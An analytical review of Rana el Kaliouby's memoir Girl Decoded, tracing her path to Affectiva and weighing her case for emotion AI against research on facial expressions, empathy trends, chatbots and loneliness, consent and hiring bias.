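# Rana el Kaliouby's "Girl Decoded" (2020): the memoir and its case for emotionally intelligent machines

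## The book and the life it tells, from Cairo to Affectiva

*Girl Decoded* is a 2020 memoir by the Egyptian-American computer scientist Rana el Kaliouby, written with Carol Colman. It follows her from a conservative family in Kuwait and Cairo to a doctorate at Cambridge, a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the top job at Affectiva, a Boston company whose software reads facial expressions. She also argues that computers should be able to sense how their users feel. Currency published the American edition, subtitled *A Scientist's Quest to Reclaim Our Humanity by Bringing Emotional Intelligence to Technology*. Penguin's website lists the British edition, from Penguin Business, with the subtitle *My Quest to Make Technology Emotionally Intelligent – and Change the Way We Interact Forever*.

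The book came out on 21 April 2020, el Kaliouby told Barrett in *Rana el Kaliouby on teaching computers to read our emotions*. She had first meant to write about the technology, its applications and its ethics, but an editor at Penguin Random House persuaded her to include her own life.

Emotional intelligence, or EQ, is the ability to understand and manage one's own emotions and to read and respond to other people's. Affective computing is the study of machines that can recognise, respond to or simulate emotion ("affect" is a near-synonym for emotion). Rosalind Picard, an MIT professor, named the field in the 1990s. Emotion AI, the commercial term and the one el Kaliouby prefers, refers to software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as facial expression or tone of voice. The work predates this term. El Kaliouby wrote in Affectiva's *Emotion Technology Year in Review*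 that the company gave its category that name in 2016.

### Kuwait, Cairo and Picard's book

El Kaliouby's parents met in a computer-programming class that her father taught. Her mother became one of the first women programmers in the Middle East and worked for the Bank of Kuwait while raising three daughters. In the opening chapter, available on Random House's *Girl Decoded* page, el Kaliouby writes that her parents spent their money on private schools instead of fancy cars or vacation homes. When she was eight, she overheard an uncle ask her father why he wasted the money on girls who would only get married, and her father ignored him.

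He was strict in other ways. She could not date until she had finished college. Her mother never took a work call at home in the evening, she told Ferriss (2020) in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*. Nor could her mother take business trips unless she could turn them into family holidays, according to el Kaliouby's interview with Warner in *Looking ahead*. As a child, el Kaliouby thought all this was normal. She says society expected her to be "a nice Egyptian girl", and by her own account she was a very good one, obedient and always eager for praise. But her father also pictured his daughters in high-powered jobs, and she writes that the person her parents raised her to be came into real conflict with the ideal of the nice Egyptian girl.

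El Kaliouby entered the American University in Cairo at 15, studied computer science, graduated top of her class and planned to come back and teach there. She needed a doctorate to do that, and a topic for the doctorate. In 1998 her fiancé found Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997) on Amazon. The book took about three months to reach Cairo, and customs held it for reasons she never understood. According to the review in Science (2020), Picard drew on neuroscience to argue that a computer must recognise, understand and even express emotions if it is to be smart and deal naturally with people. This went against the prevailing view that pure logic was the highest form of AI. El Kaliouby made it her research topic.

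In September 2001, newly married, el Kaliouby left for Cambridge without her husband, who had a software company to run in Cairo. Both sets of parents were horrified. She was lonely, and she noticed that she spent more time with her laptop than with any person. The laptop was also her main link home, but she communicated mostly through text, and her family did not pick up her homesickness from the messages, even if she was crying as she typed. The book's larger claim about an "empathy crisis" among people who deal with each other through devices grew out of that experience.

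El Kaliouby's autism research began after her first presentation at Cambridge, when a fellow student mentioned that his autistic brother had great trouble reading faces and suggested her work might help. She went to see Simon Baron-Cohen, a prominent autism researcher at the university, whose team was building a video guide to teach autistic people to recognise expressions. He let her train her program on it. She was lucky to have it, because the existing collections of filmed expressions covered only the so-called basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear, surprise), while Baron-Cohen's scheme listed 412 mental states in 24 classes.

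### How Mind Reader worked

The memoir contains little about how Mind Reader, the program she built, works. A reviewer for ACCU, a programmers' association, who was a doctoral student alongside her, warned that the phrase "dynamic Bayesian networks" is about as technical as the book gets. The technical details are in her thesis, *Mind-reading machines* (el Kaliouby, 2005), which begins by criticising earlier systems for either labelling muscle movements or sorting faces into the basic emotions. People at a computer are seldom frightened of it and are far more often thinking or unsure, so she picked six of Baron-Cohen's classes (agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure), which cover 29 more specific mental states, such as "brooding" and "baffled". Actors had performed each state in six short clips for a DVD guide, whose makers kept a clip only if eight of ten judges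 accepted it as a fair portrayal.

The program works in three layers, each covering a longer stretch of time than the one below. The timings come from *Real-Time Inference of Complex Mental States from Facial Expressions and Head Gestures*, a chapter el Kaliouby wrote with her supervisor, Peter Robinson.

At the lowest level, a face tracker places 25 points on the face and follows them from frame to frame. Some points, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes, barely move when the expression changes, so their motion shows how the head is turning. Other points show how the lips and eyebrows are moving, and the colours inside the mouth show whether it is open and whether the teeth are visible. Every five frames, or about a sixth of a second, the program outputs small actions such as "head up" or "lip corners pulled".

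The middle layer takes six of these actions at a time, covering one second, and looks for nine larger movements that el Kaliouby calls displays: a nod, a head shake, a tilt, a turn, a smile, a pucker, an open mouth, visible teeth and raised eyebrows. It uses hidden Markov models, statistical models that score how well a sequence fits a learned pattern. For example, the sequence "head up, head down, head up" scores well as a nod.

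The top layer is the dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables, with numbers for how strongly each depends on the others. It uses the variables that can be observed to calculate probabilities for those that can't. A *dynamic* network repeats this structure at every time step and links each copy to the next, so each estimate draws on the previous one. El Kaliouby built six, one for each class. In the "unsure" network, the hidden variable is whether the person is unsure, and the observed variables are the displays. Training estimates, largely by counting in the labelled clips, how often each display appears when the state is present and when it is absent, how likely the state is to persist from one step to the next, and how likely it is at the start. Because the networks run separately, a face can score high on two states at once.

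This machinery is needed because single movements are poor clues. The best clue el Kaliouby and Robinson found was the head shake, whose probability was only 0.42 higher when someone was disagreeing than when they were not.

One six-second clip shows the layers together. The actor is playing "undecided", a shade of unsure. The program picks up a head shake, a tilt, a turn, a pucker and an eyebrow raise. On the shake alone one might guess disagreement. Two seconds in, the top layer produces its first probabilities, and it keeps updating them as displays arrive. To label the whole clip, the program averages each state's probability over the T updates:

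s_i = (1/T) Σ P(X_i[t] | Y[1:t])

Here X_i[t] is mental state i at time t, and Y[1:t] is every display seen up to then. "Unsure" averages 0.89, "thinking" 0.48, and "interested" 0.39, while the other three states, including "disagreeing", average 0.10 or less. The program outputs the highest-scoring state, plus any other state above 0.6. In this case it outputs only "unsure", which is correct.

El Kaliouby tested her system on 164 of the DVD clips, each time training it on all the others. Accuracy averaged 77.4% across the six classes, where guessing would give 16.7%. But in about half the tests, the training clips for that class already included the same actor playing a different shade of it. In an earlier experiment of hers, people had reached 71% at best on videos from the DVD, though not necessarily the same ones.

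The program was less accurate on faces it had not been trained on. At a 2004 computer-vision conference, sixteen volunteers acted out the six states at a demonstration booth. Some were bearded or talking, and people moved around behind them. The program scored 63.5% overall, but only 26.7% on "thinking". Eighteen people, mostly software developers, judged the same clips and averaged 54.5%.

This was impressive for 2005, when almost nobody had tried the problem. But the win over humans means less than it sounds, because the "right" answer was whatever state the volunteer had set out to act. On some clips none of the eighteen judges chose that answer, which suggests bad acting more than bad judgement. Both tests also used only acted expressions. El Kaliouby left spontaneous ones to future work, and how far a face reveals what a person feels is still disputed.

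The memoir's milestones are smaller and happier. Warner picks out page 113, where el Kaliouby is thrilled that her software can recognise a nod with 91% accuracy. When Mind Reader finally ran, in 2004, she wanted to let out a *zaghroota*, the ululation heard at Egyptian weddings.

### From autism to advertising

Picard visited Cambridge that same year, saw the program and offered her a postdoctoral job at MIT. When el Kaliouby explained that she had to go home to Cairo after years of long-distance marriage, Picard told her to commute. The two applied to the US National Science Foundation for funding, and the foundation turned them down. According to Hackford (2020), in *Reading Your Face*, the foundation considered the project "too ambitious", and Picard decided to build it anyway and apply again. El Kaliouby joined the MIT Media Lab in 2006.

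They built an emotion prosthetic, a device meant to help with reading faces as a hearing aid helps with hearing. Autistic children wore glasses with a small camera pointing outward. Software analysed the face of whoever the child was talking to, and a voice in a Bluetooth earpiece said if that person looked, for example, bored or confused. They tried it at a school in Providence. One boy had never made eye contact with el Kaliouby and kept an iPad between them; after six months he lowered it and looked straight at her.

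The story is moving, but the evidence behind it is thin. She told Ferriss that the children improved while wearing the device, but the team never got around to testing whether the gains lasted after they took it off. By 2020 a partner company, Brain Power, had deployed about 400 sets of a later version built on Google Glass, but she still could not say whether the device taught skills that children would keep or was an aid they would always need.

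By 2009, companies were flooding the lab with requests to use the software for their own purposes, el Kaliouby recalled in a talk covered in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Emotional Face of Machine Learning*. She first thought of hiring more doctoral students, but Frank Moss, the lab's director, told her that this was no longer research and that she should start a company. MIT News reported that she and Picard soon dropped the wearable prototype and built a cloud-based version of the software.

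That autumn they pitched it to the big venture-capital firms on Sand Hill Road in Silicon Valley. El Kaliouby brought her six-month-old son and, when the babysitter cancelled, left him with an investor's receptionist. They were two women scientists, one of them in a hijab, pitching to rooms full of men, and they did all they could to avoid the word "emotion". They took the name Affectiva from "affect" for the same reason. The live demonstrations fascinated investors, but most still said no. The first investment came from Sweden's Wallenberg family, one of whom already knew Picard.

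Later investors had a clearer use in mind. Kantar, the market-research arm of the advertising group WPP, led a $5.7 million round with Myrian Capital, according to the Benton Institute's *Affectiva raises $5.7M to sense and measure emotion*. Procter & Gamble became an important early partner, and Hackford says bluntly that the attraction was commercial applications rather than autism research. The partnership brought in revenue and took Affectiva into 19 countries, while the autism idea went "on hold", a phrase the ACCU reviewer quotes.

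In an Affectiva advertising test, viewers agree to switch on their webcams and watch an ad. The software logs each smile, smirk or furrowed brow, and Affectiva combines everyone's responses into a moment-by-moment readout for the client. One early test used a Dove commercial about the pressures the beauty industry puts on a growing girl. El Kaliouby told Warner that the ad brought viewers down and never lifted them back up, and that many quit before the brand name appeared at the very end. For Mars, Affectiva used the expressions of some 1,500 people watching more than 200 ads to help predict short-term sales, and added a survey to make the predictions more accurate.

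The best defence of the detour into advertising is the data it produced. El Kaliouby told MIT News that at Cambridge she had worked with about 100 rather exaggerated expressions. By April 2020, she told Dooley in *Girl Decoded with Rana el Kaliouby*, Affectiva had analysed over nine million facial responses from 90 countries to about 45,000 ads. No autism grant would have paid for data collection on that scale. The company later opened its software to outside developers for medical uses, including autism training, and it refused surveillance work even when money was short. Still, she had conceived the technology to help people understand each other, and in its first commercial years companies used it to understand viewers.

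The better date for Affectiva's founding is 2009, the year of the investor tour, which el Kaliouby, MIT News and Science all give. Hackford gives 2010. Wamda's *US-based Affectiva raises $14M Series D* (2016) reports that el Kaliouby took over as chief executive from Nicholas Langeveld in May 2016. The founders had hired an outsider for the job at the start, though Hackford's wording suggests that she already held it in 2013, when Picard left to carry on with hardware.

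By then her marriage had ended. In Affectiva's early days she had alternated two weeks in Cairo with two in Boston, a routine she now calls insane. The publisher's summary describes "decoding herself", learning to express and act on her own emotions, as the biggest challenge of all. She told Ferriss that for most of her life she had appeared strong and bubbly while shutting out her feelings, which she did not admit even to herself. That changed when she began keeping a journal, around the time of her divorce and move to the United States. Her earlier reticence also bears on the lonely evenings in Cambridge when, she told Warner, she wanted her husband to know that she was homesick without having to say so explicitly. Software might have conveyed that feeling, but she could also have typed it to him, and the personal half of the book is about how she learned to express her feelings herself.

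## The argument that machines need emotional intelligence, and the evidence since

The day after *Girl Decoded* came out, the online publisher ChangeThis issued el Kaliouby's *Building Ethical, Empathic, and Inclusive AI*, a short essay that sets out the book's case. It starts with cruelty on the internet: people who troll the survivors of the Parkland school shooting, shame victims of sexual abuse, or ridicule anyone who disagrees with them. Borrowing a term from some social scientists, she calls this an "empathy crisis", an inability to put yourself in someone else's shoes. She thinks computers helped to cause it, and her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

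1. People understand each other largely through emotional cues, and many of those cues are expressions, gestures and tones of voice instead of words.
2. Computers are "emotion blind". They neither recognise emotion nor respond to it, so people leave their EQ behind when they go online.
3. People who live much of their lives online therefore risk losing their social skills and their compassion, offline as well.
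4. Giving up the technology is not realistic, because people depend on it too much, and it would be a terrible mistake anyway.
5. So the technology has to learn to sense emotion.

The essay assumes the first step. The book comes closer to stating it in a line that Hackford quotes, where el Kaliouby writes that computers have trained people to act as if nobody could read anyone's emotional cues. She illustrates the whole argument with the messages she sent home from Cambridge, which looked cheerful even though she was crying.

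El Kaliouby writes that her goal is "to humanize technology before it dehumanizes us", though she does not want machines that have feelings. She calls herself a pragmatist about how much of life now happens on screens. She also relies on Daniel Goleman's bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* for the claim that EQ, rather than IQ, decides success in business, relationships and even health, which is a much bolder claim than she needs for her argument.

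She promises a wide range of uses. Glasses with "emotion decoders" would help autistic children in social situations. Cars would take over from drivers who are too angry, distracted or tired, and prevent millions of accidents a year. Watches, phones and even refrigerators would detect mental and physical illness years before its onset. Virtual assistants would track their users' moods and offer support. Recruiters would match people to jobs with less unconscious bias, and teaching software would adapt to how engaged a student is.

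The argument doesn't support most of the uses on this list. The empathy crisis is a problem between people, so it supports only computers that sense emotion and pass the information on to another person. In most of the promised uses, the computer acts on the information itself. A car that detects that its driver is tired, for example, doesn't make anyone more compassionate. The idea that fits the argument best came up at an online event in May 2020, where, according to Hackford, el Kaliouby imagined building emotion AI into the platforms people use to communicate. Even that would do little about trolls, who would probably be pleased to learn that their target was crying.

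El Kaliouby's more modest case is for an emotion prosthetic, an idea she extends from autistic children to everyone in a passage that Thrive Global published. Stress can make a normally perceptive person inattentive, cultural differences and stereotypes can cloud judgement, and a stroke or hearing loss can take away the ability to process emotion. She was struck by Baron-Cohen's view that people can train their empathy. But she compares her device to canes, glasses and hearing aids, which help people only while they use them. If the device works like glasses, it could help a great many people without improving their own empathy.

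### Whether empathy is falling

The best-known evidence for a decline in empathy comes from questionnaires. *Changes in Dispositional Empathy in American College Students Over Time* (2011), by Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing, combined 72 samples, totaling 13,737 American students, who had answered the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. The students rated how well various statements described them, such as statements about feeling concern for the less fortunate or trying to see both sides of a disagreement. Scores for concern fell the most, and scores for taking other people's perspective fell too. The drop was steepest after 2000. Scores for getting absorbed in fictional characters and for feeling distressed in emergencies did not change.

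This fitted el Kaliouby's story well when she was writing. But *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018* (2023), by Konrath and a partly different team, extended the series and found that concern and perspective-taking had both been rising since about 2008, as smartphones and social media spread among students. Devices might still do harm if something else was raising empathy faster than they lowered it. But if more time on emotion-blind machines meant less empathy, empathy should have kept falling.

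Both studies rely on students' self-reports, so the fall and the later rise could each partly reflect changes in how young people like to describe themselves. Neither measures trolling, and a small minority can do a lot of it even while the average person grows kinder. El Kaliouby may be right that the internet has become more vicious, but the claim that American students are suffering a general and continuing loss of empathy is hard to defend.

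### How much a face reveals

Affectiva's products depend on a link between people's facial movements and their feelings. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, led the most thorough challenge to that link. According to Scientific American, editors at the journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* recruited researchers with opposing views to survey the evidence together. Whenever the researchers disagreed, they broadened the search. Feldman Barrett and four co-authors published the result in 2019. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* covered more than 1,000 studies and concluded that much of the work on detecting emotions by computer was misguided, according to Northeastern Global News' *Amazon's A.I. Emotion-Recognition Software Confuses Expressions for Feelings* (2019).

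Feldman Barrett's standard example is anger. In remarks that the Association for Psychological Science reprinted from The Verge, she says people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not angry.

The second half of that matters as much as the first. How strongly a scowl points to anger depends on how often angry people scowl, how often other people do, and how common anger is in the situation. Suppose people scowl in 30% of angry moments and in 5% of all others, and that one moment in twenty is angry. (Only the 30% is based on her figure; the other numbers are invented for illustration.) Then

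P(angry | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.24

and about three scowls in four are false alarms. In the middle of a quarrel, where perhaps half of all moments are angry, the same formula gives 0.86. The same face is a poor clue for a camera that knows nothing else and a good one for a friend who knows what just happened.

Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants that supports the same conclusion. People having one of the six basic emotions made the expected face only 22% of the time on average, and the correlation between face and emotion averaged 0.31. So the link is real but weak, even in studies designed to test the theory that each basic emotion has its own expression.

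Supporters of that theory, many of them followers of the psychologist Paul Ekman, accept that expressions vary a lot, but they attribute the variation to things that interfere between the emotion and the face: social rules about what to show, efforts to control a feeling, differences in facial muscles, and errors of measurement. This may well save the theory, but it doesn't help the software, which only sees the face after all that interference.

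Even actors, whose job is to make feelings visible, also vary in how they express an emotion. They might scowl, frown or even laugh when portraying anger, and a scowl sometimes expresses concentration, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*. This poses a difficulty for Mind Reader, which was trained on acted clips. The judges who vetted those clips probably rejected much of the variety that Le Mau and colleagues found.

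The link also looks weaker outside the West. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes an experiment in which Americans and Hadza, a people of Tanzania, named the emotion in six posed faces in their own words. The Americans gave the expected word about equally often for all six. Among the Hadza, 65% called the scowling face angry, but for four of the six faces they gave the expected answer no more often than chance. Anger was also their most typical label for a wrinkled nose, the textbook expression of disgust.

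Still, this evidence concerns what people can read in a face, and a camera might detect more. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* accepts that observers from different cultures agree only on how pleasant and how intense a feeling looks, but reports patterns spread across the face that go with specific emotions and that pleasantness and intensity cannot explain. If that finding holds up, el Kaliouby's case for using cameras is stronger than the studies of human observers suggest.

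### Why machine learning has not settled it

In 2005, the year of el Kaliouby's thesis, emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) uses this example in explaining why machine learning has not ended a century of argument over how to classify emotions. A painting has no feelings to measure, so the percentages show only how the software divided its confidence among the categories its designers had chosen.

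Semantic space theory, a rival to both Ekman's and Feldman Barrett's views, is an attempt to derive emotion categories from data. According to an abstract from the Association for Psychological Science, it holds that there are more than 20 distinct kinds of emotion, which blend into each other without sharp boundaries. Its supporters use it as a basis for machine-learning models. Some of the evidence for the theory came from a brain-scanning study by Horikawa and colleagues, in which five people watched more than 2,000 short videos. The researchers found that brain activity corresponded to other people's ratings of the same videos on 34 emotion categories.

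Westlin, Singh and colleagues, including Feldman Barrett, reanalysed those scans in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025). They object that the original analysis kept only the parts of the brain whose activity the emotion ratings predicted best, and then sorted each person's data into 27 clusters, a number taken from earlier work on the ratings. Such a procedure is likely to reproduce its own assumptions. Westlin and colleagues compressed each person's whole-brain data separately and used a statistical criterion to set the number of clusters, which came to between 11 and 14 depending on the person. On average, two people's clusters had only about 7% of their videos in common, and the clusters shared almost no information with the emotion ratings (about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1).

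This is a good criticism of the original method, but weaker evidence that the categories are not there. The clusters also shared almost no information (0.026) with ratings of what the videos showed. Brains respond to what people are watching, so a method that misses this could easily miss emotions too. Five people is also a very small sample for either side to rely on.

The training data is the more pressing problem for commercial software. Programs that classify facial expressions reach up to 96.8% accuracy, but *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) points out that they learn from extreme examples of each basic emotion, which are rare in everyday life. Such expressions may be rare even in infancy, according to a study of what babies see that KU News reported in *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*.

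Newer systems do better on subtler expressions. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) examines models that take in both images and text. Scoring these models only on the text they write underestimates their ability. With a better reading of their output, they move from below to above the level at which experts agree with each other on fine-grained facial emotion. This settles a serious question from Mind Reader's day, whether software can label a face as well as an expert. It doesn't answer Feldman Barrett's objection, because the experts are also judging only the face.

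### Voice, context and something to check against

El Kaliouby partly agrees with her critics. According to Hackford, she complained at the May 2020 event that most of the technology industry takes a simplified approach to emotions, and she acknowledged that hand gestures and intonation carry emotion too. In her thesis, she had already rejected the six basic emotions as a guide to how people behave at a computer. But in Hackford's account, Affectiva's method still ends by mapping combinations of expressions to emotions, which is the step her critics dispute.

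The obvious remedy, adding voice and words, brings its own difficulty. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) compares three ready-made programs on the same speech, one working from the text, one from the audio and one from the face, and finds that they often disagree about the emotion. The face program's output also frequently changes mid-utterance. Some of the disagreement may come from faulty facial data, which the paper acknowledges. Some may be informative, since a cheerful sentence in a flat voice can mean that the speaker is unhappy. To choose which channel to rely on at a given moment, a system needs context that more sensors alone do not supply: who is speaking, to whom, and what has just happened.

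Another way around the problem is to predict something testable instead of an emotion. At the event, el Kaliouby described a system that would track a person's signs of stress or depression and alert family or doctors when they depart from that person's baseline. Such a system doesn't need a universal code of expressions. It only needs the changes to accompany illness, and doctors can test whether they do.

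Clifford (2022), in *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, reports such a test. A program trained on 400,000 faces analysed 493 people, some healthy and some with dementia or milder problems, while they viewed images in a memory test. Those who scored 24 or less on a standard cognitive assessment showed fewer positive expressions, more negative ones and more expression overall. The program could distinguish them well from higher scorers, largely regardless of age, sex, race or mood, but it could not identify the cause of the impairment. This result does not depend on whether a frown meant sadness. However, the people it identified were already impaired, and el Kaliouby promised detection years before onset. To test that, researchers would have to film healthy people and follow them to see who became impaired.

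Pain is a harder case. Cole (2026), in *Beyond the Pain Scale*, describes software that Cori Espelien, a researcher at the University of Virginia, is developing to detect and classify pain from the face. It is meant for patients who cannot report their own pain. They have the most to gain from it, but its accuracy is also hardest to check on them because they cannot confirm the results. Drowsiness in drivers is easier to check, since researchers can compare the camera's results with how long someone has slept or whether the car drifts. Recruitment software that judges candidates by their expressions has perhaps the weakest basis of all the promised uses, because it has to infer a feeling from a face and then predict job performance from that feeling.

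### Chatbots and loneliness

El Kaliouby expected computers to gain emotional intelligence through cameras. The biggest change since 2020 came through text, which had hidden her homesickness from her family. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five standard tests to six language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tests describe situations and ask, for example, what someone probably feels or what would best help them. The models, all now well out of date, averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in the tests' original studies.

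To test whether language models just react to words like "sad" and "furious", *Whether, Not Which* (2026) examined the models' inner workings as they processed passages with emotional meaning but no emotion words. It found two separable mechanisms. One detects whether a text is emotional, and works without such words. The other identifies which emotion it is, and works better when such words are present.

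"Emotion-blind" was a fair description of most computers in 2020, but it is plainly wrong for a chatbot in 2026, which detects emotion in what people write and adjusts its replies to it. As far as anyone knows, chatbots do not experience emotion, but el Kaliouby never asked for that. Her complaint still holds in a narrower form, because a chatbot that works from text alone has no access to anything its user leaves out. If she had typed a cheerful message to one while crying, it would have had little more information about how she felt than her family had.

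Trials so far have had mixed results on whether such machines leave people better off. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. It seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. This is good evidence that the empathetic assistants el Kaliouby proposes could help people, at least over minutes or days.

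A longer trial is less encouraging. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, where Affectiva began, published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At first the voices seemed to leave people less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people.

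That last result bears most on el Kaliouby's hopes, but it is also the least certain. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but people chose how much to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. Neither trial was designed to measure whether people who spend time with emotionally responsive machines become any better at understanding each other, which is the question most important to her argument.

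## The book's rules on consent, surveillance and bias, and the law that followed

El Kaliouby knew that computers able to record people's emotions could do real damage, so she proposed a set of rules, the main one being consent. In her companion essay, she writes that companies must use emotion AI only with the user's full knowledge and agreement, and that the user should be able to opt out at any time. In WBUR's *Why This Woman Wants Our AI To Understand Our Feelings* (2017), she had already called consent "non-negotiable" because emotional data is so personal.

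Another rule is that training data should represent all ages, genders, ethnicities and regions. Otherwise, she warns, developers will create a new form of discrimination that will be very hard to undo. She told Ferriss that a company can't get diverse data without a diverse team, and she meant diverse in more than gender and ethnicity. Affectiva took on high-school interns, and its marketing chief, an art historian, helped plan its products.

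El Kaliouby considers the technology neutral, so her remaining rules make people responsible for keeping it in check. She says developers should be highly selective about whom they license it to, and should face penalties if they license it to "bad players." Consumers should use their buying power, as they do with fair-trade goods, and avoid companies that let others use their AI to spy on ethnic minorities. She accepts that some regulation is necessary, but thinks the issues are so complex and the technology moves so fast that the industry has to take the lead. This is one reason Affectiva joined the Partnership on AI, a consortium that drafts best practices. Its eighty-odd members included technology giants as well as critics such as Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union.

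Buying power is the weakest of these checks. It works when the customer is also the person whose face the software reads, as with a car buyer. But advertisers buy Affectiva's ad tests and employers buy hiring software, so a job applicant who dislikes the software can't switch to another brand.

### The money Affectiva turned down

The rule against surveillance was tested when a venture-capital fund backed by the CIA took an interest in Affectiva. According to *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2018), el Kaliouby and her colleagues turned down an unspecified amount of money after some soul-searching. She told O'Brien that they were not interested in "applications where you're spying on people".

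El Kaliouby has since told Ferriss that an intelligence agency offered Affectiva almost $40 million when the company had nearly run out of money, and that refusing could have put it out of business. Frey (2022), in *How We Can Bring Emotional Intelligence to Technology*, covers a talk in which she dated the offer to 2011. She said Affectiva was then two months from missing its payroll, and the agency would fund it only if it turned to surveillance. The company refused and raised a smaller amount from other investors.

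These are probably accounts of the same offer, although in one it comes from a fund and in the others from an agency. She is the only source for the $40 million figure. If it is right, the offer was very large for a company of that size. Affectiva raised $50 million in venture capital between 2009 and April 2019, according to Roland Berger's *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology*. Even if the true figure was much smaller, turning down money when you can barely pay your staff is better evidence of sincerity than anything in the essay.

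Affectiva also refused to do airport work, security work or lie detection. El Kaliouby told Ferriss that with a fast enough camera, the company's software could already detect the fleeting "microexpressions" that she says people show when they lie, but that the company chose not to sell this. Because faces are unreliable evidence of feelings, that choice probably spared some honest people from being wrongly judged to be lying.

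Her objection to surveillance was less absolute than these refusals suggest. In 2017 she told WBUR that Affectiva might reconsider security work one day, as safety became more of a concern. A city later asked to use the software to pick out suspicious behaviour through cameras it planned to install everywhere. Frey reports that the company debated the request heatedly, because the technology might help to prevent school shootings but people could also use it to discriminate. Affectiva concluded that the technology wasn't ready yet. That is an odd reason for a company with a consent rule, because the people walking past the cameras wouldn't have opted in even if the software were better.

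A refusal also binds only the company that makes it. O'Brien quotes Robert Work, a former Pentagon official, as saying that Google's decision to leave a military drone-footage project hurt, but that other companies would carry on.

### Who is free to say no

Consent is easiest to defend in Affectiva's ad tests, where viewers switch on their own webcams, but even there the company depends on others to obtain it. In its *Privacy Policy*, Affectiva promises never to collect data without informed consent, but explains that its customers, or their clients, recruit most of the viewers and set the terms. Affectiva has no direct relationship with these viewers. When outside developers build its software into their own products, the developer is generally legally in charge of the data. Affectiva must also disclose personal information to public authorities that lawfully request it for national security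 or law enforcement. It reduces the risk by storing facial data separately from identifying information, but declining an agency's investment doesn't prevent agencies from obtaining data through such requests.

The harder cases are those where refusing can harm the person. An applicant who refuses to let software analyse a video interview may not get the job. An employee who opts out of a system that measures engagement may look disengaged, and a pupil cannot easily leave the classroom. Each of them can tick a box to agree, but the right to leave at any time gives them little protection.

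El Kaliouby recognizes part of this problem. Hackford reports that she wants to correct the imbalance of power between people and the technology companies that profit from their data. In the 2022 talk she warned that emotion AI at work could be "like Big Brother", but added that, as a leader, she would love to know whether her team was engaged, stressed, depressed or lonely. She didn't explain how team members could comfortably refuse to let their boss measure them.

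Illinois also relies on consent. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act was the first American law to require candidates' agreement before software analyses their videos, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Applicants at least learn what is happening, but the law does nothing for those who need the job too much to refuse.

A Hungarian regulator took the imbalance more seriously when it ruled in 2022 against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the regulator reasoned that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

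### Bias and the job interview

Diverse training data solves one problem, which is that a program trained on few Japanese faces may miss expressions on them. Affectiva ran into this kind of difficulty. El Kaliouby told WBUR that Brazilians are more expressive than East Asians, so the company tuned its software to detect subtler expressions in Japan.

But better data on faces doesn't fix a doubtful inference from expression to emotion. Suppose a program detects every scowl correctly in two groups of people. One group scowls in 5% of its calm moments and the other in 15% (the numbers are invented), perhaps because its members scowl when they concentrate. If the program treats every scowl as anger, it will wrongly label calm people in the second group angry three times as often. Adding a million more faces from that group won't help, because the program already detects their scowls correctly.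 Fixing the error would take reliable records of what people felt, which are much harder to collect than videos.

This matters most in hiring, where el Kaliouby promised that emotion AI would "eliminate much of the unconscious bias". In the 2022 talk she described how applicants could send in videos, an algorithm could select among them using their faces and voices, and a human interviewer could then watch the videos in the resulting order. She answered the worry about bias by saying that human interviewers are biased too, while the algorithm is "blind to all humans". The ACCU reviewer finds the same view in the book, that if anyone is going to read faces in job interviews, el Kaliouby would rather it were her algorithm than a person.

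El Kaliouby's own findings call the word "blind" into question. She told WBUR that women in the United States smile more than men, but that in Britain there is no difference. So a program that rewards smiling would favour American women over American men even if it had no data on anyone's sex.

HireVue, a large American video-interview company, tried something close to what she proposed. It used Affectiva's emotion database, according to Privacy International's *Emotional recognition technology enters recruitment*. The campaign group EPIC (2021) had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools, which the company said could measure traits such as "emotional intelligence", were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. SHRM reports that it had done so in March 2020, a month before *Girl Decoded* came out.

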